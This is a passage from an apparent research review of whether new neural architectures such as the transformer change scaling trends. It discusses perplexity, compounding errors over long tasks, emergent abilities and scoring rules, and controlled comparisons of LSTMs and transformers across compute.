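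He and others on his side therefore asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions. If abilities really jump while perplexity falls smoothly, they argued, he should be able to name a measurable ability and bet that it will jump. One participant found it suspicious that only the quantities said to be smooth were easy to measure. Yudkowsky admitted that statements such as "GPT-3 started to be useful" make poor bets, and that choosing the right milestone beforehand is much harder than recognising it afterwards.

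This is a fair criticism of his position as a forecasting method, since a theory that allows jumps anywhere is hard to refute. It does less damage to his objection to the perplexity graph, because he could be right that the graph leaves out something important without being able to say when that thing will arrive.

The participants had a similar disagreement about revenue. If GPT-3 was the first language model to sell well, revenue would stay at zero for years and then suddenly rise, with no matching break in the perplexity trend. The commenter who had plotted the graph answered that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that the curve would probably look continuous after that. Both descriptions can be true of the same product, and a business planning for the next two years would care a great deal about when the first sale came.

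### Whether the transformer was a break in the trend

Christiano also did not count the move from the LSTM to the transformer as an abrupt advance, because its measured effect was not very big. He said he would be surprised by an innovation that made the difference between not scaling and scaling. A critic objected that the transformer was exactly such an innovation. In the curves of Kaplan and colleagues, LSTMs fall behind transformers as they grow, and the critic thought they were performing poorly by about 100 million parameters. Without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent millions of dollars on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little improvement and stopped.

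Christiano answered that nobody can observe this alternative history. Researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention by 2017, so anyone imagining it has to specify which ideas are missing and what everyone would have worked on instead. The recurrent model RNMT+ gives his answer some support, since it had well over 100 million parameters and still kept up with the transformer, though only on translation.

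The question came up again in 2025, in the discussion of an essay by Thane Ruthenis. He expected a single new architecture, perhaps in the 2030s, to lead very quickly to AI that could take over the world, and gave the transformer as an example of a discontinuous step. One supporter added that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. Another participant correctly objected that Hestness and colleagues had found power laws for recurrent language models in 2017.

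Thomas Kwa, another participant, argued that perplexity over time shows essentially no break when transformers arrive. The slope may have changed by less than a factor of two, and even that might come from a switch between two ways of measuring progress at about the same date. Ruthenis's scenario would need a roughly eightfold change. In Kwa's view, developers had already begun to spend rapidly growing amounts on compute, and transformers made better use of it, which encouraged further spending.

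If Kwa is right about the compute, the architecture may still have mattered, even without a break in the trend. An architecture that makes additional compute worthwhile would have a small effect on perplexity in its first year and a larger one as budgets grew. Plotted by date, this would look like a change in slope, as would an increase in spending for any other reason.

One participant replied to Kwa with what they called an instinctive guess, that the best technology of one period often does not descend from the best of the period before. Engineers did not develop cars by improving horses, for example. A new approach tends to start out promising in theory but bad in practice, and people adopt it once it becomes marginally better than the old one. Performance therefore looks continuous even though the design has changed completely.

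This guess would explain why the first winning margin is so often small. Suppose an old design gains one point a year on some benchmark and a new one gains three. The gap changes by two points a year, so the new design leads by at most two points in the first annual comparison it wins. Five years later it leads by at least ten. But a design that never builds such a lead, such as the Evolved Transformer, can win its first comparison by the same margin. The original transformer also fits the guess imperfectly, since it set records in the paper that introduced it.

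### What changed along with the architecture

The three GPT papers contain one direct comparison of architectures. In the first paper, Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the same pre-training and fine-tuning procedure. The average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1, though the LSTM did better on one task. Keeping the transformer but leaving out pre-training reduced the average to 59.9, much lower than the pre-trained LSTM's score. The comparison between architectures may be unfair to the LSTM, which had one layer while the transformer had twelve.

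GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on about 14 times as much text. OpenAI also doubled the maximum input length, filtered the web pages differently and spent far more on compute. Almost everything except the architecture changed, so a change of architecture cannot explain why GPT-3 could do so much more than GPT-2. The transformer may still have contributed, if a recurrent model would have gained less from the same increases.

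The GPT record shows that a smooth and largely predicted fall in loss can accompany a large change in what people can do with a model. It cannot show how often this happens, because people went back to study GPT-3's perplexity only after the model had proved useful. It also cannot separate the effects of architecture, size, data and spending, which are not independent of one another. OpenAI had a reason to pay for a 175-billion-parameter model because the loss of smaller transformers was still falling predictably as they grew. It would have had much less reason to do so if their loss had leveled off.

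## How a small difference in score can mean a large difference in use: the theory

Several theoretical arguments explain how a small change in an average, such as the fall in perplexity from GPT-2 to GPT-3, can accompany a large change in usefulness. Most use simple mathematics, so whether they apply to real models depends mainly on whether their assumptions hold.

### Errors compound over long tasks

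Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length as the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

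H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 98% | 34 | 5 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 98 to 99 per cent gains only one point on a benchmark but can complete tasks twice as long. Improving from 50 to 60 per cent extends the horizon only from 1 step to 1.4, even though the gain in score is ten times larger. The argument therefore applies to models that are already reliable at single steps.

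It also means that progress can seem to be slowing when it isn't. To double its horizon three times, a model that starts at 98 per cent accuracy has to reach 99, then 99.5, then 99.75, so each gain is half the one before. Sinha and colleagues note that these shrinking gains could underlie the steady doubling of METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different theoretical setting. It finds that part of the error allowed at each step shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, and that no constant error rate above zero is low enough for tasks of unlimited length.

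The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Taking p from a benchmark score of 98 per cent also assumes that the model has a 2 per cent chance of failing each item. The model might instead always solve 98 items in a hundred and never solve the other two. It would then always complete a long task made up of steps it can solve and always fail a task that includes a step it can't solve, so the formula would be wrong about both.

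### What happens when models carry out long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep up a simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

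The experiment used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger models kept the total correct for significantly more turns. A benchmark of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them.

Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy on each turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

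To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Adding errors to the record reduced accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct record, but they also made more mistakes when the record contained errors. This may be because next-token prediction trains a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

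So errors are not independent, and for these models the formula overstates the horizon. Self-correction, by contrast, lengthens the horizon. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step repairs half its errors before they do damage, its horizon rises from 69 steps to 138. If it repairs nine in ten, the horizon rises to 693 steps.

Some newer models avoid the first problem. Developers have trained "thinking" models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and the thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The results were mixed, however, when the researchers asked models to correct old mistakes by rechecking earlier totals. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of space for text because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

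Failures on more realistic tasks also show little self-correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves and succeed. Another limitation is that an AI model annotated the runs.

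*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Long runs tend to either go well or derail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. The numbers in the table are therefore a rough guide at best.

The differences in horizon can nevertheless be very large. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions thinking models could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, a factor of 18. If the formula held exactly, those figures would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99 and 99.81 per cent, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points.

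### An average can hide a new ability

A large improvement on a few tokens barely changes the average loss. Suppose that 1 per cent of tokens require some ability that the old design lacks, and that a new design raises the probability of the correct token for them from 0.05 to 0.5. The loss on each of these tokens falls from 3.00 to 0.69 nats, a drop of 2.30. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.023 nats, and perplexity falls by about 2 per cent, for example from 20 to 19.5.

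A model could achieve the same fall in loss by raising the probability of every correct token by 2.3 per cent, say from 0.05 to 0.051, which few users would notice. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, starting from a perplexity of 20, the old design could also match the new loss with about 17 per cent more compute, but it might still lack the ability. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss would reflect the modest saving in compute but not the change that mattered to users.

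This arithmetic doesn't show that real improvements are so concentrated, and there is evidence that they usually aren't when the architecture stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. When the data and architecture are fixed, average loss seems to be a good guide to a model's abilities.

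Changing the architecture could break this link, because a new design may improve predictions for some kinds of token much more than others. For example, it may particularly help with tokens that require associative recall, such as a surname that appeared earlier in the text. Du and colleagues cite a study in which models with different architectures had the same loss but performed differently after further training on specific tasks.

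### Lower loss and combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give another reason why a small fall in loss can matter. Most of a good model's loss is unavoidable, since a writer can continue almost any sentence in several ways. They use a scaling law that researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

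where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.11. With ten times as much of both it gives 1.86. The total has fallen by only 12 per cent, but the avoidable part has halved, from 0.50 to 0.25.

Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the avoidable part of its loss. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 nats, all of it avoidable.

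The theory connects loss to skills by assuming that understanding any passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and that the model's average loss on these questions closely follows the avoidable part of its ordinary loss. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require the skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on passages that require all of them.

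The theory's central result is that dividing the avoidable loss by a whole number m guarantees the same competence at combinations of m skills as was previously guaranteed at single skills. After one halving, the model is as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and after two, it is as good at groups of four.

The proof for pairs joins passages two at a time. If a model fails on 10 per cent of passages, it fails on at most 20 per cent of these double passages. If its error rate halves to 5 per cent, that limit falls to 10 per cent. Each double passage draws on twice as many random skills, which can be regrouped into pairs. Double passages then relate to pairs of skills exactly as single passages relate to single skills, so the earlier guarantee applies again. Because skills are mixed at random, only a small fraction of them can have errors in a large share of their passages,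 even if the model's errors fall in the worst possible places.

A model could not have learned all these combinations from examples. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to draw eight of them, and a training set of 10¹³ tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. In this theory, a model gets better at handling new combinations as its loss falls, without separate practice.

In theory, a new architecture that lowered the total loss from 2.11 by 5 per cent would remove 21 per cent of the avoidable loss. That is much more than 5 per cent, but well short of the halving that the result for pairs requires. The effect is stronger for better models. Starting from 1.86, the same 5 per cent reduction would remove 37 per cent of the avoidable loss.

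The assumption about multiple-choice questions is probably the weakest part of the argument. A model can assign too low a probability to the next word because of an author's style or an obscure name, and these errors may have little to do with understanding. The guarantees also apply only to text like the training data, and Arora and Goyal accept that a model may never learn some skills or combinations. Their only test is an illustrative conversation with a chatbot, so the theory shows how lower loss could extend a model's abilities but is weak evidence that it does.

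### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

If small improvements can have large effects, some abilities should appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores at 13 billion parameters. Another is the rise in scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

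Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right. The horizon formula uses the same expression. For a five-digit answer, accuracy is 3 per cent when p is 0.5, 33 per cent when p is 0.8 and 77 per cent when p is 0.95. The average number of wrong digits falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

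They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent of these jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. They then produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

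Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

Du and colleagues argue from further measurements that some of the jumps are real. On MMLU, a similar Chinese test and two sets of mathematics word problems, their models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam-style tests, they also tried scoring rules that give partial credit. One of these, the probability given to the correct answer, showed the same threshold. Another, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved before the threshold, but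 only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by learning to guess evenly, without knowing any more answers.

This is good evidence of a threshold in their models, but performance climbed gradually after it. Their findings are thus compatible with the view of Schaeffer and colleagues that many abrupt jumps are artefacts, especially since the 2023 paper does not deny that some emergent abilities could be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, remains discontinuous under other scoring rules, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

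Partial credit also helped less than the 2023 paper suggested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to one reduced that share to 40 per cent. The Brier score did no better, and ordinary accuracy did worse.

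A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A larger model may give more probability to the correct answer and still get the question wrong because a plausible wrong answer has gained even more. This effect may partly explain a gap of a point or two between two architectures on such a test.

### When the work itself is all-or-nothing

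Much practical work gives no partial credit, like the scoring rules that critics of emergence often cite to dismiss apparent jumps. A payment has to reach the right account, and a program that fails to start is useless. For people who rely on such work, the jump is real even if every probability inside the model changed smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the best scoring rule may depend on what people want, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgements have thresholds of this kind.

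For other tasks, an output with a small error is still useful. A reader can understand a translation with one clumsy phrase, and a programmer can often fix a single bug faster than they could write the whole program. In those cases, a benchmark that fails an output for any error exaggerates the difference between two models.

How much a small gain matters therefore depends on how long the job is compared with a test item. Suppose the job has ten times as many steps as a test item, and both succeed only if every step is right. If the errors are independent and the steps equally hard, the success rate on the job is the test score raised to the tenth power. Raising the test score from 90 to 92 per cent then raises the success rate on the job from 35 to 43 per cent. If the job has the same number of steps as a test item, the success rate rises by only 2 points.

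This argument does little to explain the transformer's two-point lead in translation. BLEU rewards matching sequences of up to four words, so one wrong word can spoil several matches. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, the score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. By this account, BLEU should have magnified a small difference in word-level errors. If the score understated a large improvement, this is more likely because BLEU treats important and unimportant words alike and because the test sentences did not test what was new.

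### Where architecture enters the theory

None of these arguments is specific to architecture. The horizon formula takes an error rate, and the skill theory takes a loss. More data, more compute or better post-training can improve either number, just as a new architecture can. Du and colleagues list architecture among the factors they did not study, beyond checking two other transformer families with slightly different designs.

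One case collected by Wei and colleagues shows the risk of crediting architecture too quickly. GPT-3 failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because GPT-3 processes each token using only the text before it, and they suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance while still using only the preceding text.

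Scale isn't the whole explanation either. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM had better data and some differences in design, and nobody has separated the two effects because that would require training many large models.

Architecture may matter more directly when a task requires several operations in sequence. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a network needs might grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps in a reasoning problem. If so, a network's design could determine whether it can do a task at all, regardless of its average loss. Models can partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which greatly increased the number of additions they could do in one turn in the running-total experiments.

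In the same experiments, Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with a modern recurrent layer, completed more additions in a single turn than some larger models that use only attention. Sinha and colleagues regard this as a hint that architecture affects long tasks, but they compared finished models and did not hold the training data or post-training constant.

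## Controlled comparisons of architectures across scale

In a controlled comparison, researchers train competing architectures on the same text. To find out whether one architecture's advantage grows with compute, they have to train each one at several sizes and tune it properly.

### A gain that depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new design needs C/f(C) compute to match the loss that the old design reaches with C. For example, f(C) might be 2 at one compute budget and 10 at a larger one.

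If the avoidable loss falls as a power of compute for both designs, the way the gain f changes with scale depends on the two exponents. If the exponents are equal, f is constant. For example, if both exponents are 0.09 and one design's avoidable loss is 5 per cent lower at every budget, f stays at about 1.8.

Now suppose the two designs have the same avoidable loss at some starting budget, but the exponent is 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one. At k times that budget, the gain is k^(1 − 0.08/0.10), or k^0.2.

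| Budget, relative to the start | New design's avoidable loss at equal compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10% higher | 0.4 |
| 1 | the same | 1 |
| 100 | 9% lower | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 17% lower | 6.3 |
| 10 million | 28% lower | 25 |

The difference looks even smaller in the total loss. Suppose the old design has 1 nat of avoidable loss and 1.9 nats of unavoidable loss at 100 times the starting budget. The new design then lowers the total from 2.90 to 2.81, or by about 3 per cent. A team that tested both designs at a hundredth of the starting budget would find the new one worse and might well abandon it.

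### The LSTM's growing disadvantage

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers on C4, a large collection of web text. In the retro transformers, they returned four components to roughly their 2017 form. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. These are tiny models, and the final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs.

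The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, separately for each model family. At each of 11 network widths, they tried eight rates in short runs and estimated the best one. They then fitted a rule to these estimates to choose the rate for the full runs. The LSTM had one layer because two layers did worse. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it raised an LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

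The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reduce its avoidable loss to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77 times.

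The gap in loss was not small, however. According to the fitted curves, the total loss at 10¹⁷ FLOPs is about 4.8 for the LSTM and 4.2 for the transformer. That 0.6-nat gap is about as large as the one between the smallest and largest GPT-2 on Penn Treebank, though the two figures come from different text and use different units. One likely reason for the gap is that this LSTM had no attention, whereas the best recurrent translation systems of 2017 used it. The experiment therefore compares designs that differ more than those that competed on BLEU, and its figure of 77 probably overstates how much the transformer improved on the best recurrent systems of its day.

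### How far the curves can be trusted

By the 6ND estimate, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a hundredth of what Vaswani and colleagues used to train their big transformer. The figure of 77 is therefore an extrapolation. The fitted curves match the measured points very closely, but *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts results outside the fitted range. Nobody has tested this LSTM curve at the scale of the 2017 transformer. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes power laws as only a good candidate for how neural networks improve with data, because few studies had tested alternatives.

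Small errors in an exponent also matter more the further one extrapolates. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

They consider tuning a major source of uncertainty. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. In their own test, changing dropout alone shifted the LSTM's loss by 0.6 nats, as much as the difference between the architectures at 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

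Two other choices may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The models processed text in pieces of 128 tokens, which avoided the long passages where an LSTM's memory is weakest. But training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, so it was given little direct training in retaining information for longer than that. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, quotes somewhat different figures from the same research: gains of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 28 at 10¹⁷ and 91 at the 2017 budget. The extrapolated figure differs most in absolute terms, but gains rise with compute in both sets.

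### Refinements to the transformer since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues also measured the effect of individual improvements by replacing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute needed to reach a total loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting the parameters with AdamW instead of the older method SGD | 1.67 |
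| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU in the network that processes each position | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains did not multiply. Multiplying the individual gains would make the modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Removing one part from a system designed around it can exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

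These figures depend on the method of measurement. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The 2.7 is much closer to the 3.55 expected from multiplication, which weakens the evidence that the newer refinements overlap.

In these experiments, the 2017 change from LSTMs to transformers increased the rate at which loss falls with compute, raising the exponent from 0.067 for the LSTM to 0.089 for the retro transformer. Later refinements raised it only to 0.093 for the modern transformer and mostly lowered the curve by a constant factor.

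Mixture-of-experts designs may be an exception. They contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, so a model can have more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these designs and instead assumed a constant 2-fold gain based on earlier research. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates differ too much to reliably establish the size of the gain, but both suggest that assuming a constant gain is too cautious.

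### Earlier comparisons on text and speech

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the input as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but could not match them on later tokens. This is what we would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size memory is the problem, since there is little to remember at the start. It also suggests that the LSTM's disadvantage depends on how long the input is.

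Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the proportions of a transformer mattered far less. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. But on their curve for model size, reducing the loss by 3 per cent takes about 50 per cent more parameters.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, made a similar comparison on speech. They trained models to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. The models had the same input and output stages and differed only in the part between, which was either an LSTM or a transformer. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the transformer improved faster with scale. The transformer's exponent for compute was 0.197, compared with 0.167 for the LSTM, so halving the avoidable loss would take about 34 times as much compute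 for the transformer and 64 times as much for the LSTM.

These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.4, compared with 1.9 in the text experiments. The curves also cross, as in the worked example, so a test of only small models would have favoured the LSTM. Both designs approached the same unavoidable loss, which Droppo and Elibol think may come from the data. They did not test whether lower loss led to better speech recognition.

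### Designs that do well only at some sizes

An early lead can also disappear. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the transformer with about ten alternatives. They trained more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on language tasks. The table shows four of the designs. Each cell gives the loss in nats, then the SuperGLUE score, where higher is better.

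| Size | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 / 56.9 | 2.45 / 57.1 | 2.35 / 57.0 | 2.88 / 48.8 |
| Small | 2.02 / 65.3 | 2.04 / 66.2 | 1.97 / 67.4 | 2.44 / 51.1 |
| Base | 1.75 / 74.0 | 1.79 / 70.5 | 1.71 / 74.5 | 2.23 / 53.4 |
| Large | 1.61 / 78.3 | 1.62 / 77.1 | 1.56 / 74.3 | 2.16 / 52.4 |
| XL | 1.49 / 81.5 | 1.55 / 78.3 | 1.49 / 82.9 | – |

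The Evolved Transformer, which had beaten the original on translation, scored slightly higher on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes and about three points lower at the largest. The GLU transformer adds gates to the network that processes each position. Its loss was 0.12 nats lower than the plain transformer's at the smallest size and no lower at the largest. Part of the difference at the smallest size may have come from extra parameters, since the GLU model had 26 million and the plain transformer had 16 million.

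The Performer approximates the comparison of every pair of tokens, using compute that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It started behind the plain transformer, and the gap widened with scale. From base to large, the Performer's loss fell by 0.07 nats, half as much as the plain transformer's.

Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's results, and the plain transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not the best at every size. They advise caution about spending heavily on designs that change attention drastically, and suggest that this risk may explain why most leading language models stayed close to the original transformer.

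The experiment may have favoured the plain transformer, because the training recipe closely followed that of T5, an earlier Google transformer, and different designs might need other settings. Each line is also based on only a few model sizes. Tay and colleagues warn, for example, that they scaled up their largest mixture-of-experts model poorly and that its result does not represent what the design can do.

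They also found that loss did not always predict performance after fine-tuning well. Three of their models had the same loss, 1.61, but very different scores on SuperGLUE. The large plain transformer scored 78.3. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, scored 68.0. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces the encoder's attention with a fixed, learned way of mixing tokens, scored 58.9.

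### Experiments that found little change in the exponent

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reached the opposite conclusion about exponents. Hestness and colleagues trained models on progressively larger datasets and chose the best model size for each. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, the two recurrent designs they compared on language, shared an exponent of about 0.066. Using four LSTM layers instead of two raised the loss by about 1.5 per cent but did not change the exponent. At that exponent, about 25 per cent more data would offset the increase.

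They found the same in speech recognition. One system had a purely recurrent core and the other added attention, but both had a scaling exponent of about 0.30 for character error rate. This is evidence against the claim that attention always improves scaling, although both systems still used LSTM layers to process the audio.

If architecture never changes the exponent, small experiments are enough to choose a design. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and then scale up the winner, provided the datasets are large enough for the power law to apply. The results of Tay and colleagues suggest that this method would sometimes pick the wrong design.

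Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, brought the question back to translation. They trained an ordinary transformer, a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, and a transformer with only a decoder. Each model had about 300 million parameters, and the datasets ranged from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs. They fitted the loss with

L(D) = α(1/D + C)^p,

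where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, α sets the height of the curve, and C reflects the limited capacity of a model of fixed size. One exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three designs well. They conclude that more data can make up for a slightly worse architecture. When data is the only limit, their coefficients imply that the hybrid needs about 8 per cent more of it than the ordinary transformer.

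But the two designs also differ in C, which is 0.057 for the transformer and 0.078 for the hybrid. So although they share an exponent, the gap between them grows with more training data. The hybrid's fitted loss is about 3 per cent higher with 1 million sentence pairs and about 11 per cent higher with 512 million, because by then capacity limits both models more than data does. More data could not close this gap at that model size. A larger hybrid might catch up, but it would use more compute.

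A difference in what they measured helps to reconcile the two groups of studies. Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues measured how loss falls with data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues and Droppo and Elibol measured how it falls with compute. Two architectures can learn equally well from extra data even if one needs more parameters to do so. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, the best model size for a four-layer LSTM grew with the 0.78 power of the amount of data, compared with about 0.69 for the two-layer version. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so the two versions would have slightly different compute exponents despite sharing a data exponent.

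The results may also depend on which designs were compared. Hestness and colleagues included no transformers among their language models, and the two translation models that Bansal and colleagues compared most directly both had a transformer encoder. Bansal and colleagues say they do not know whether their result would hold for very different architectures.

The data can also change the exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, and the exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. Two designs may improve at similar rates when both can learn the patterns in the data, and at different rates when only one can. The LSTMs that kept up on early tokens and fell behind on later ones fit this idea, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

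### Image recognition

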